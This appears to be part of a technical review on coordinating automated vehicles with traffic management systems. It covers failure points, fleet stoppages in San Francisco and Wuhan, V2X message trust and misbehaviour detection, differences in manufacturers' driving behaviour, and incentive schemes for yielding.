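The location of the central computer determines how many vehicles lose guidance when it fails. Suppose a computer works 99.9% of the time and is down for almost nine hours a year. If each intersection has its own computer and they fail independently, about 1% of trips through ten intersections will encounter a failure, but the vehicle can drive normally at the other nine intersections. If one cloud centre serves the whole city, a given trip is less likely to encounter a failure, but every vehicle loses guidance during those nine hours.

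### Coordination without a centre

Vehicles can avoid depending on a central computer by settling the crossing order among themselves. Varma, Quan and colleagues (2026) simulated such a method for intersections without traffic lights in *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks*.

Each vehicle keeps a number between 0 and 1, called its "opinion", where 1 means go and 0 means yield. This number affects how fast the vehicle approaches. It falls when a conflicting vehicle announces its decision to go and rises when one announces its decision to yield.

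The decision itself comes from a separate test. Within 5 metres of the centre of the intersection, each vehicle calculates the earliest interval in which it could cross:

from t + d / v_max to t + (d + L) / v_max

Here t is the current time, d is the vehicle's distance from the centre, v_max is its speed limit for the maneuver, and L is the combined length of the intersection area and the vehicle, 14.5 metres. Where paths cross, the vehicle may go if its interval overlaps by less than 0.6 seconds with that of every conflicting vehicle that has already committed. Otherwise it yields. Vehicles heading for the same exit lane need a margin of 1.5 seconds.

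Varma and colleagues simulated all 81 combinations of left turns, right turns and straight crossings for four vehicles, and no vehicles collided. They report times for three cases and compare them with the times under a first-come, first-served rule.

| Case (simulated) | Last vehicle leaves, first come, first served | Last vehicle leaves, without a centre |
|---|---|---|
| Four left turns | 22.20 s | 22.25 s |
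| Mixed maneuvers | 17.09 s | 17.20 s |
| Same maneuvers, one vehicle starts 1 m closer | 17.09 s | 12.50 s |

According to the paper's abstract, the method was faster wherever vehicles had significant conflicts, but in two of these three cases it was marginally slower. The large gain in the third came from moving one vehicle forward by a metre, which let it use a gap it would otherwise have missed. The benefit therefore depends heavily on small differences in when vehicles arrive.

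Varma and colleagues' method needs no central computer but still depends on radio messages. A vehicle checks for conflicts only with neighbours that it knows have committed to crossing, so if it misses a neighbour's announcement, it could commit to crossing at the same time. Varma and colleagues did not test the method with lost messages, and they assumed that every vehicle followed its path perfectly. Heß and colleagues' protocol handles lost messages more safely because it treats a missing reply as a refusal.

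In *SwarmDrive*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated lost messages at one intersection where an obstacle blocks a car's view. Each car runs a small language model that assigns probabilities to possible actions. When the model is uncertain, the car requests its neighbours' probabilities and combines them with its own, giving more weight to vehicles closer to the conflict zone. The car ignores replies that take longer than 200 milliseconds.

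| Arrangement | Time per decision | Crossings without collision or other failure |
|---|---|---|
| One car alone (simulated) | 145.0 ms | 68.9% |
| Cars cooperating over a conventional radio link (simulated) | 218.9 ms | 83.5% |
| Cars cooperating over an assumed 6G link (simulated) | 151.4 ms | 94.1% |
| Large language model in the cloud (reference value, not run) | 510 ms | Not tested |

At the simulated speed of 14 m/s, the car would travel 7.1 metres during the cloud delay and 2.1 metres during the 6G one. But the cloud delay of 510 milliseconds is specific to a cloud-hosted GPT-4, a much larger model than those in the cars. A central planner that runs a simple traffic model could respond far sooner. The 6G figure is optimistic because it is based on an assumed network delay of 5 milliseconds and a loss rate of 1.2%.

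Successful crossings fell gradually as more messages were lost, from 95.3% with no loss to 85.9% with 20% loss and 76.9% with 40%. A car that received no help could still use its own estimate. In a simulation where the loss rate rose with the number of participating cars, success peaked at 92.6% with four cars and dropped to 86.5% with eight.

### Fleet stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan

The largest failures on public roads have involved robotaxi companies' remote support, not a road authority's traffic management system. They still show what can happen when many vehicles depend on one organisation at once.

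On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistance worker before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for a response and added to the congestion.

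Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The company reported no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose far above normal, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or almost two per vehicle. More than 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. The company notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for remote workers. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency personnel had moved a vehicle.

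The remote centre was still online but had too few people to answer requests. A small excess of demand can cause long waits. If workers can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive, 300 will be waiting after half an hour, and a new request will wait three minutes. Averages from normal days are a poor guide to the capacity needed, because a power cut makes many cars send the same request at once.

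Waymo's remedy lets its vehicles decide more for themselves. The company can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that its cars wait for fewer confirmations there, and staff receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The centre still supplies information about the whole area.

The stoppage also suggests a need for more central coordination. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately. A traffic management system that covered all the cars could work out the order.

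Similarly, on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters reported that at least 100 vehicles were affected and that police blamed a "system failure". Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Police reported no injuries, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

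The day after the stoppage, police were still investigating the cause. "System failure" could mean a lost connection, a failed server or a software fault in every car, so Wuhan is weaker evidence than San Francisco about dependence on a remote centre. It does show that stopping, a reasonable response for one car that cannot determine how to proceed, can be hazardous and disruptive when a hundred cars do it together. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the authorities responded by suspending new licences for highly automated vehicles, including for Baidu's competitors.

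Central control can also prevent such problems. In November 2026, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service because of heavy rain and flooding, CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). This one decision covered the whole fleet, so no car had to detect the flooding itself.

A road authority's system would face some risks that a robotaxi company's centre does not, because the authority's computers and sensors stand beside the road, often at the same intersections as the traffic lights. The San Francisco outage would have shut down a roadside planner that had no backup power just as the lights went dark and vehicles most needed help deciding the order in which to cross.

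## Whether vehicles and infrastructure can trust each other's data

A traffic management system can also send false information while it is online. Suppose a roadside unit reports to an approaching car that the pedestrian crossing behind a parked van is empty, and recommends keeping to 50 km/h. The car has to establish whether the message came from the roadside unit, whether the crossing is empty, and whether 50 km/h is suitable for this car. A genuine message based on accurate data can still recommend an unsuitable speed if the car has worn tyres.

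### What a signature proves

V2X senders sign their messages digitally. Each sender has a secret key, and a certificate from a recognised authority contains the matching public key. A receiver can use the public key to confirm that the certificate's holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

A valid signature does not show that a message's contents are true. Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2022), in *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service*, call false data in validly signed messages "authenticated-but-wrong". Such data can come from an attacker who controls a legitimate vehicle's radio or from a faulty sensor in an uncompromised vehicle. The permissions that ETSI proposes for binding instructions do not prevent this problem, because a sender may be entitled to give an order and still base it on wrong data.

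Signatures stop outsiders from getting forged messages accepted. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) tested forged messages in a coordination system for aerial vehicles. In one test, the system rejected all 166,744 invalid messages with authentication, but accepted 163,874 without it. The results for replayed old messages were almost the same.

### Checks in the vehicle

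A vehicle can check a message against its own sensors and map. If a nearby vehicle reports that it is changing lanes, a camera can confirm that the vehicle is there, and the map can confirm that the lane it is moving into exists.

The vehicle can also check whether a message is physically plausible. For example, a car whose reported position jumps five metres in a tenth of a second would have to be travelling at 180 km/h. Fixed limits are less reliable. Monteuuis and colleagues show that a reported speed far above the legal limit may be false or may come from an ambulance.

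Some false messages look reasonable on their own. A sender could make incompatible agreements with two neighbours, neither of which knows about the other. A vehicle that refuses every request is also hard to identify because any single refusal may be legitimate. Monteuuis and colleagues identified 16 possible attacks on SAE's J3186 maneuver protocol and rated eight as high-risk. In 2022, they found that standards specified detectors for false status and hazard messages but not for false maneuver messages.

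ETSI's study lets vehicles reject implausible or inconsistent messages. It also lists a potential requirement for vehicles to detect misbehaviour and report it to the security system and their partners in the maneuver. ETSI cautions that redundancy protects against hardware failures but is not a sufficient defence against attacks. Two identical receivers can both accept the same false message, whereas data from a camera, a map and a radio are more likely to conflict.

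### Keeping a safe stop available

A vehicle can also check whether following the advice would leave it able to stop safely. Heß, Lattarulo and colleagues describe such a run-time check in *Fast Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Automated Vehicles*. The ordinary planner proposes an action based on how traffic will probably develop. Before the vehicle carries it out, a separate verifier looks for an emergency maneuver that would bring the vehicle to a standstill after it has completed part of the action. This maneuver must avoid a collision for anything other road users might do within set worst-case limits, and despite errors in the vehicle's own measurements and control.

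One way to represent those limits is a reachable set, which contains every position another road user could occupy at a given time. For a car at position x₀ with speed v₀, maximum acceleration a and maximum braking b, the positions along its lane after time t run from

x₀ + v₀t − ½bt² to x₀ + v₀t + ½at²

as long as it has not stopped. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s² will be between 6 and 11.5 metres farther on after one second. The emergency maneuver has to avoid that whole range, plus the car's length and a margin for measurement errors.

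If the verifier finds a safe emergency maneuver, the vehicle carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it carries out the emergency maneuver from the previous cycle, which the verifier has already approved. As a result, a vehicle that starts with a safe way to stop always has one.

Because the calculation takes time, a new action starts one planning cycle after the measurement, and the matching emergency maneuver can start only after two. At ten cycles per second, two cycles take 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. With slower computers, vehicles would have to keep longer gaps and give up tight merges.

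The same check could work for roadside advice, because it depends on the proposed motion and not on who proposed it. In Heß and colleagues' lane-change trial, a vehicle verified that it could stay safe before agreeing to make room for another.

The guarantee no longer holds if another road user moves faster than the model allows, a measurement error exceeds its assumed limit, or a road user is missing from the model. It also covers the vehicle only until it stops, so another vehicle might still hit it afterwards. *Fast Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* tests the ordinary planner and does not measure how well the verifier works.

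### The crossing behind the parked van

Infrastructure is most useful where the vehicle cannot see, which is also where the vehicle cannot check what it receives. The parked van shows what this costs. Let T now be the time between a pedestrian emerging from behind the van and reaching the car's path, τ the car's reaction delay, v its speed and b its braking. If the car is less than vT away when the pedestrian appears, it passes first. If it is farther away, it has to stop, so it needs

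vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ vT, which gives v ≤ 2b(T − τ)

Suppose the pedestrian has 1.5 metres to cover, and the car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers that in one second, so the car may drive at up to 46 km/h. A child running at 3 m/s takes half a second, and the limit drops to 17 km/h. This ignores the possibility of the child running into the side of the car.

A cautious car without roadside information therefore has to slow to 17 km/h. Braking from 50 km/h and accelerating back, both at 2 m/s², delays it by about three seconds. If it trusts a message that the crossing is empty, it avoids this delay, but if the message is false, it could hit the child at about 40 km/h.

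Run-time verification does not remove this dilemma. If the worst-case model includes a hidden child, the car slows down whatever the roadside unit reports. If the model leaves the child out because the roadside unit reports that no one is there, the guarantee depends on that report being true.

A false warning is usually less harmful than a false all-clear. If the roadside unit reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the car loses a few seconds, although sudden hard braking could cause a rear-end collision. A reasonable rule is therefore to let unconfirmed information make a vehicle more cautious but never less. Under this rule, the vehicle can't save time by acting on an unconfirmed all-clear, even in the places where roadside sensors could help most.

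Independent confirmation could recover some of that saving. For example, a vehicle on the far side of the van could report that it also sees an empty crossing. Monteuuis and colleagues say that most of the defences they suggest need such extra information from honest neighbours or onboard sensors. Two cameras connected to the same compromised computer would not be independent.

### False reports from vehicles

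A traffic management system can be misled too, because it relies on the positions, speeds and intentions that vehicles report. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that adjusts traffic lights to approaching vehicles. In earlier tests at real intersections in Arizona and California, I-SIG cut total delay by 26.6%.

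Chen and colleagues simulated one vehicle that had a valid certificate but sent false data about its own movement. In the worst case, total delay rose by 68.1%, which made traffic 23.4% slower than without I-SIG. In a model of a real intersection based on traffic counts from an hour of video, queues blocked entire approaches. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

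One report had so much influence partly because the roadside computer was too slow to run the planning method with its best settings, and the simplified settings gave a single vehicle too much weight. Faster computers would solve only part of the problem. Until about 95% of vehicles are equipped, I-SIG has to estimate the positions of unequipped vehicles from the equipped vehicles' reports, and false data distort that estimate. The signal hardware limits the damage by enforcing minimum and maximum green times regardless of the software's commands.

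Chen and colleagues recommended checking vehicles' reports against roadside sensors. Shen, Wan and colleagues later developed such a defence for I-SIG in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. Cameras cannot check every report, because they work to about 100 metres while radio messages arrive from more than 300. Within camera range, the detector compares each vehicle's report with sensor measurements. Beyond it, the detector uses a model of how drivers follow one another to estimate where the vehicle should be. It then recalculates the signal plan without the most suspicious vehicles to see whether their reports had a large effect.

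In simulation, the detector caught at least 95% of false reports, with a false-alarm rate of at most 7%. When every vehicle was connected, it made no errors. Running it live raised the false-alarm rate by up to five percentage points because the detector had less time to observe unequipped vehicles as they came into camera range. A delay of several seconds is acceptable here because the congestion took about 18 minutes to build up, but it would be far too long for a maneuver.

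If dishonest vehicles are rare, a detector with a 7% false-alarm rate will flag mostly honest ones. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 sends false data and the detector's rates apply to individual vehicles. Among 10,000 vehicles, it would flag nine or ten dishonest ones and about 700 honest ones. An operator could reasonably ignore a flagged vehicle's data and treat the vehicle as unequipped, but should not revoke its certificate on that evidence alone.

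False reports can also affect other vehicles directly. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,870 vehicles. Of these, 374 sent false messages and 150 others adjusted their speed to the messages they received. There were 66 collisions without false messages and 105 with false data about speed and forward motion. With each of the other eight groups of false messages, there were between 60 and 76.

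The researchers simulated one traffic scenario with fixed random settings, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also switched off the simulator's safe-speed check while vehicles were following commands. The collisions therefore show the danger of acting on messages without an independent safety check, but they don't show how often real vehicles would crash.

Gaber and colleagues also recorded a false message causing an honest vehicle to start moving. The vehicle then truthfully broadcast its movement, and another vehicle reacted to that broadcast. Checking the broadcast would have revealed nothing wrong.

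### Misbehaviour detection and trust scores

Misbehaviour detection means looking for senders whose messages are false or break the rules. Researchers often test detectors on recorded messages with known errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026), for example, uses the public VeReMi dataset. The selected errors include false positions and speeds, and messages with correct values that the sender deliberately delays. Gaber and colleagues point out that recordings cannot show how vehicles' reactions to a false message change later traffic.

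A trust score combines the results of many checks. In Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a coordinator at an intersection scores each vehicle from 0 to 1. It checks whether the vehicles that should be able to see a given vehicle report seeing it, whether its first reported position is consistent, whether its motion is physically possible, and whether it follows the intersection's rules. The score is

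τ = R / (R + P + h)

where R is the evidence from passed checks, P is the evidence from failed ones and h is a constant that keeps the score low until enough evidence has accumulated. Older evidence counts for less, because the coordinator multiplies R and P by a factor γ below 1 at each update.

Failures count much more than passes. Each passed check adds 0.6 to R, while physically impossible motion adds 50 to P. With γ = 0.9 and h = 1, a vehicle that passes all four checks every time reaches a score of 0.96. One impossible movement cuts it to 0.31, and the vehicle then needs 33 clean updates to get back above 0.9, the threshold for full trust. A check that involves other vehicles counts for less if their scores are low, which makes it harder for vehicles sending false data to raise one another's scores.

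*Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles Using Trust-Aware Robust Event-Triggered Control* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2024) uses trust scores to set safety margins. Each vehicle keeps a safe distance from the one before it in the crossing order. If that vehicle has a low score, it also keeps a safe distance from vehicles further ahead, up to the nearest trusted one. Margins can be smaller around trusted neighbours. In one simulation with 30 vehicles, using the scores reduced average travel time from 30.1 to 25 seconds.

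The coordinator can also move vehicles suspected of being fake, meaning they exist only as radio messages, to the back of the queue. A real vehicle passes a suspected fake only if its own sensors detect nothing there. In simulations with fake vehicles, this brought travel times almost back to what they were without an attack.

Ahmad and colleagues prove that the method is safe even if the coordinator mistakes a real vehicle for a fake, provided that the other vehicles' sensors detect that vehicle. In simulations of such mistakes, about 95% of runs were free of collisions when onboard object detection was 85% accurate, and nearly all were at 95% accuracy.

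Islam (2026), in *Trust as a Field*, extends trust scores from vehicles to stretches of road. The trust value T at position x and time t is a weighted average of the scores of nearby vehicles:

T(x, t) = Σᵢ τᵢ K(x − xᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)

Here τᵢ and xᵢ are the score and position of vehicle i, and K is a bell-shaped function that gives closer vehicles more weight. For example, if K has a standard deviation of 25 metres, T is 0.55 at the position of an untrusted vehicle (score 0) with a fully trusted vehicle 25 metres away on each side.

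In Islam's simulations, an untrusted vehicle in flowing traffic created a narrow band of low trust that moved with it. In a traffic jam, the vehicle stayed in one place and lowered trust there for much longer. Islam then tested whether software could reconstruct these patterns on a one-kilometre road using measurements from six roadside units. A method that accounted for the vehicles' movements had an error about 29% lower than one that used only the place and time of each measurement.

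A road operator could use such a map to find places where it should rely less on vehicle reports. The map would be a poor basis for judging an individual car, since a car that sends accurate data appears less trustworthy when it drives near one that sends false data. Islam takes the vehicles' scores as given and uses only artificial traffic, so the results do not show that the method can detect false data.

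### What a compromised centre could do

Both trust-score systems for intersections assume an honest coordinator. The harm an attacker could do by taking over the traffic management system depends on how much authority that system has. The table compares this harm across the three main designs. The comparison is inferred from how each design works, because the studies above did not test such an attack.

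| Design | What the attacker could send | If the vehicle's checks work | If the checks miss the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Pointless or badly timed maneuvers | Vehicles decline and drive normally | A vehicle accepts a dangerous maneuver |
| Allocated time window | The same window for two conflicting vehicles, or no windows | Vehicles stop before the conflict zone and traffic backs up | Both vehicles enter the zone together |
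| Planned trajectory | Conflicting paths for many vehicles at once | Vehicles switch to fallback trajectories, perhaps all at once | Vehicles collide with one another or with pedestrians |

With time windows, the outcome depends on how early the vehicles see each other. A car approaching at 41 km/h that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop. If a building hides the other car until both are closer than that, checking the zone comes too late. With planned trajectories, checking only whether the vehicle can physically follow the path would not stop an attack.

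A vehicle's right to refuse a recommendation also protects it less if the system making the recommendation supplies the data for evaluating it. In Koopmann and colleagues' design, the traffic management system sends vehicles both the recommendation and a list of the road users it has detected. An attacker could recommend a lane change and delete from the list a cyclist who makes it dangerous. A vehicle whose own sensors could not detect the cyclist would still decide for itself, but based on false information.

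A compromised roadside unit affects one intersection, while a compromised cloud centre could affect a whole city, just as when either breaks down. Ahmad and colleagues give this as a reason to leave control in the vehicles, since an attacker can then target only a limited number of them.

Engineers can also limit what a central command can do. In the Nashville test cars that accepted acceleration commands, a false target speed could have caused congestion but could not have overridden the cars' own safety limit.

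## Differences between manufacturers and the cost of refusals

Two vehicles can receive the same accurate data and the same request and still respond differently, because their manufacturers have chosen different limits. One may open a gap for a merging car while the other drives on. A traffic management system that plans for both has to predict how each will respond or make a plan that works either way.

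### What varies between vehicles

A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 2 m/s² slows to 36 km/h in two seconds. If its manufacturer limits ordinary braking to 1 m/s² for comfort, the car needs four seconds, and a merging car due to enter the gap after two has to wait. Acceleration limits have a similar effect when a car has to clear a conflict zone quickly.

Sensor range affects which requests a car can safely accept. Suppose a car is asked to move into a lane where traffic is 50 km/h faster. To have five seconds' notice, it must detect an approaching vehicle about 70 metres behind. A car whose rear sensors reach only 50 metres should refuse, although one with longer-range sensors could safely accept.

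Manufacturers also choose how much distance to add for safety and how much delay to accept to help another road user. They rarely publish these settings, so researchers infer them from the vehicles' behavior. The most detailed measurements are of adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a car at a chosen distance from the one ahead.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control*, combined test data on 17 car models from eight manufacturers. They found that the distance s from one front bumper to the next grows roughly in a straight line with speed v:

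s = Tv + d

Here T is a time gap and d is a constant distance. Drivers can choose between several settings. The table shows the fitted values for four of the models and the resulting distances at 50 km/h.

| Car | Shortest setting | Longest setting | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model X | 0.50 s + 11.4 m | 1.18 s + 15.7 m | 18 to 32 m |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0.47 s + 15.5 m | 2.21 s + 11.3 m | 22 to 42 m |
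| Tesla Model S | 1.03 s + 9.7 m | 2.39 s + 9.6 m | 24 to 43 m |
| BMW i3 s | 1.33 s + 7.9 m | 2.15 s + 7.8 m | 26 to 38 m |

At the shortest settings, the distances differ by 8 metres, or about 0.6 seconds of driving. The driver's choice of setting affects the distance even more. Knowing the manufacturer is also not enough to predict the spacing. Li and colleagues compared several models from each of four manufacturers, and only two manufacturers used the same spacing across the models tested.

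Response times also vary. Li and colleagues cite tests by the European Commission's research centre in which ACC systems took between 0.6 and 3.7 seconds to respond to the car ahead. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 43 metres in the 3.1 seconds between the fastest and slowest responses. According to *openACC* (2020), which describes the database from those tests, even a single controller's behaviour changes with the road, the weather, the speed and the size of the disturbance. A central planner therefore cannot rely on one stored response time for each vehicle model.

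Slow responses also affect the vehicles behind. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, review whether a line of cars is "string stable", meaning that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car. In one simple model, this requires

T ≥ 2τ

where τ is the time the car takes to adjust its speed. A car with τ = 1.5 seconds would need a three-second gap, but the international standard for ACC provides for gaps of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial systems are not string stable, because manufacturers put the comfort of their own passengers first and accept slow responses.

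*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) reports a test with eight identical cars. A disturbance of 6 mph (10 km/h) grew by another 19 mph (31 km/h) along the line, until the last car became too slow for its ACC and returned control to the driver. A request to slow down slightly can therefore disrupt the cars behind much more than the car that accepts it.

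### Evidence from automated vehicles

ACC is driver assistance, and most of the cars in these tests date from 2015 to 2019. Newer data on automated vehicles also show large differences, but those differences are harder to attribute to manufacturers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, the open-source software that Yu and colleagues used in their simulated vehicles. In simulation, it overreacted to 81% of vehicles that cut in ahead of it, but its initial response was aggressive in 51% of cases where a vehicle travelling in the same direction drifted into its lane. It was involved in collisions in 8 of the 14 kinds of situation. A single "caution" score would hide the difference between maneuvers.

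Comparisons between fleets depend heavily on where the cars drove. *FollowNet* (2023) found the longest time gaps in data from Lyft's automated cars and the shortest following distances in data from Waymo's, but suggested that the short distances may reflect congested city streets. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared Waymo's public dataset with independent recordings of commercial robotaxis in Phoenix. Driving behaviour differed even after the researchers corrected for measurement error, so a company's published data may not describe the cars that a city's traffic system will have to deal with.

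*From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025) found that individual vehicles, automated or not, can differ more from one another than the average automated vehicle differs from the average human-driven one. *ULTra-AV* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) converts data from 13 sources into a common format, which makes such comparisons easier. These data describe how vehicles follow one another but do not measure how readily they would accept a request by radio.

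### How one manufacturer's scores can change the decision

In Koopmann and colleagues' payoff matrix, the neighbour scores 2 for slowing down to let the blocked vehicle change lanes. Suppose a second manufacturer builds the neighbour and rates this outcome at −3 because its customers dislike braking. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | Neighbour slows down | Neighbour keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
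| **Blocked vehicle changes lanes** | (4, −3) | (3, −2) |
| **Blocked vehicle slows and stays in lane** | (−2, 1) | (1, 0) |

If the blocked vehicle changes lanes, the neighbour now gets a higher payoff from keeping its speed (−2) than from yielding (−3). The blocked vehicle still gets a higher payoff from changing lanes, whatever the neighbour does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore that the blocked vehicle changes lanes and the neighbour does not yield.

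This is not the recommended pair, and Koopmann and colleagues do not explicitly say that the maneuver should be rejected in this case. They define finding an equilibrium as signing a binding contract, so an implementer who followed them literally would commit the blocked vehicle to moving over without a gap. The software needs an explicit rule that no maneuver takes place when the equilibrium does not match the recommended pair.

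Multiplying all of one manufacturer's payoffs by ten does not change any equilibrium, but it can change the result of a rule that picks the pair with the highest total. The table shows the results of both rules for the altered matrix.

| Blocked vehicle, neighbour | Total | Total if neighbour's scores × 10 | Total if blocked vehicle's scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes lanes, slows down | 1 | −26 | 37 |
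| Changes lanes, keeps speed (equilibrium) | 1 | −17 | 28 |
| Stays in lane, slows down | −1 | 8 | −19 |
| Stays in lane, keeps speed | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Three pairs of actions initially tie for the highest total score. If the neighbour's scores are multiplied by ten, the highest-scoring pair has both vehicles slow down and neither change lanes. If the blocked vehicle's scores are multiplied instead, the recommended lane change scores highest. The multiplication changes the units of the scores but not either vehicle's preferences. In the original matrix, the recommended pair scores highest at all of these scales, so a test using only that example would not reveal the problem.

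A rule based on totals therefore needs a common unit, such as seconds of delay. Choosing the unit still doesn't settle how many seconds of delay equal a hard braking maneuver or a passenger's discomfort.

### Why a manufacturer might overstate costs

Rescaling does not affect the equilibrium rule, but a vehicle can still gain by misreporting. As in the earlier example, a neighbour that honestly reports −1 for yielding has to yield. If it reports −3 instead, the vehicles presumably carry on without cooperating, so the neighbour scores 0 instead of −1 and the blocked vehicle scores 1 instead of 4.

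A manufacturer that sells many cars has a reason to be more generous, because its own customers are sometimes the ones who need a gap. Suppose each accepted request costs one car 2 seconds and saves another 7, figures similar to those from the road tests at Ulm-Lehr. If the manufacturer's cars make up a share m of those asking for help, and cars meet at random, each acceptance changes its customers' total travel time by

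7m − 2 seconds saved

A manufacturer's customers save time overall from an acceptance only if its share, m, exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. If its share is 10%, its customers lose 1.3 seconds with each acceptance, although traffic as a whole gains 5 seconds. If two cars benefit each time, as they did at Ulm-Lehr, the threshold falls to about 14%. Smaller manufacturers therefore have the strongest reason to refuse and rely on others to yield.

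### Payments, credits and mandatory yielding

One remedy is to pay the vehicle that yields. If the payoffs in the last example were in euros, any payment between 1 and 3 would leave both vehicles better off than if neither cooperated. Lin, Li and Jabari (2019) simulated such payments in *Pay to change lanes*. Both the paying and the yielding vehicles benefited, and traffic flow improved slightly at densities between free-flowing and jammed. They consider the method best suited to optional lane changes, where no vehicle has to buy a gap to avoid an obstacle.

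Payment makes yielding worthwhile, but it also gives vehicles a reason to overstate their costs. A neighbour that expects to receive up to 3 euros can claim that yielding costs it 2.90, even if the true cost is lower. Auctions can remove this incentive by separating a vehicle's bid from the price it pays. If three cars bid 1, 3 and 4 euros to cross first, the highest bidder wins but pays 3, the second-highest bid. Changing its bid would not change this price unless it bid below 3 and lost. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) studies auctions in which honest bidding is the best strategy.

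Vehicles can misreport times as well as costs. If an intersection manager serves vehicles in order of reported crossing time, a car that will arrive in 6 seconds could report 5 to get ahead of one due in 5.5. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) presents an allocation rule under which vehicles gain nothing by misreporting their times.

Using money to decide who goes first also favours wealthier people. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) proposes points that users cannot buy, and gives two automated vehicles at an intersection as an example. A vehicle earns points by yielding and spends them by going first. If it can choose how many to bid, it can save points for urgent trips. Tradable credits also compensate people who yield, but they still give wealthy users a lasting advantage.

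A points system works only if vehicles take their future trips into account, as *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019), an earlier paper on the idea, states. A hire car that crosses a city only once gains little by saving points. The system's operator would also have to decide whether a balance belongs to a car, its owner or its manufacturer. If all of a manufacturer's cars shared a balance, the manufacturer could have its ordinary customers yield to earn priority for those on an expensive subscription.

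The law could require vehicles to yield unless yielding would be unsafe. This would involve no payments or points, but it would give manufacturers a reason to describe comfort limits as safety limits. Regulators could check those descriptions against the vehicle's records. If a car regularly brakes at 3 m/s² to follow its own route, its manufacturer cannot plausibly claim that braking at 2 m/s² for another vehicle is unsafe.

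### How refusals add up

A maneuver that needs every vehicle's consent becomes less likely to go ahead as the number of vehicles grows, even if each vehicle rarely refuses. If each of n vehicles accepts with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that they all accept is pⁿ. The table uses p = 0.9.

| Vehicles that must accept | Probability that all accept | Average number of proposals needed | Acceptance rate needed for 90% agreement |
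|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 94.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 97.9% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.9 | 99.0% |

A reply took about half a second in Heß and colleagues' trial. If each proposal takes that long, ten vehicles need 1.4 seconds on average to agree. At 50 km/h, they travel 20 metres in that time. The third column also assumes that earlier refusals don't affect a new proposal's chance of success, which is optimistic if the same vehicle keeps refusing for the same reason.

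Vehicles' decisions are not independent when they share a reason to refuse. A pedestrian near the road may make all ten refuse. Ten cars with the same software may also apply the same threshold to similar conditions. In the extreme case, they always accept or refuse together, and the probability that all accept is 0.9 for any number of vehicles. If there are two brands of five cars each, and each brand decides as a block independently of the other, the probability is 0.81.

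Vehicles can also have opposing interests, which makes agreement less likely than in the table. If a plan gives one car a larger margin by taking it from another, the second car rejects the proposals that suit the first. In the worst case, ten vehicles that each accept 90% of proposals could never agree, because a different one refuses each time. For five such vehicles, the lowest possible probability of agreement is 0.5.

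Splitting a plan into smaller ones can reduce the effect of refusals. If ten vehicles can form five separate pairs, each pair has an 81% chance of agreeing, and about eight vehicles take part on average. A single plan for all ten succeeds only 35% of the time, so an average of 3.5 vehicles take part. At a busy intersection, however, the pairs' paths may cross, and the vehicles would then need a joint plan.

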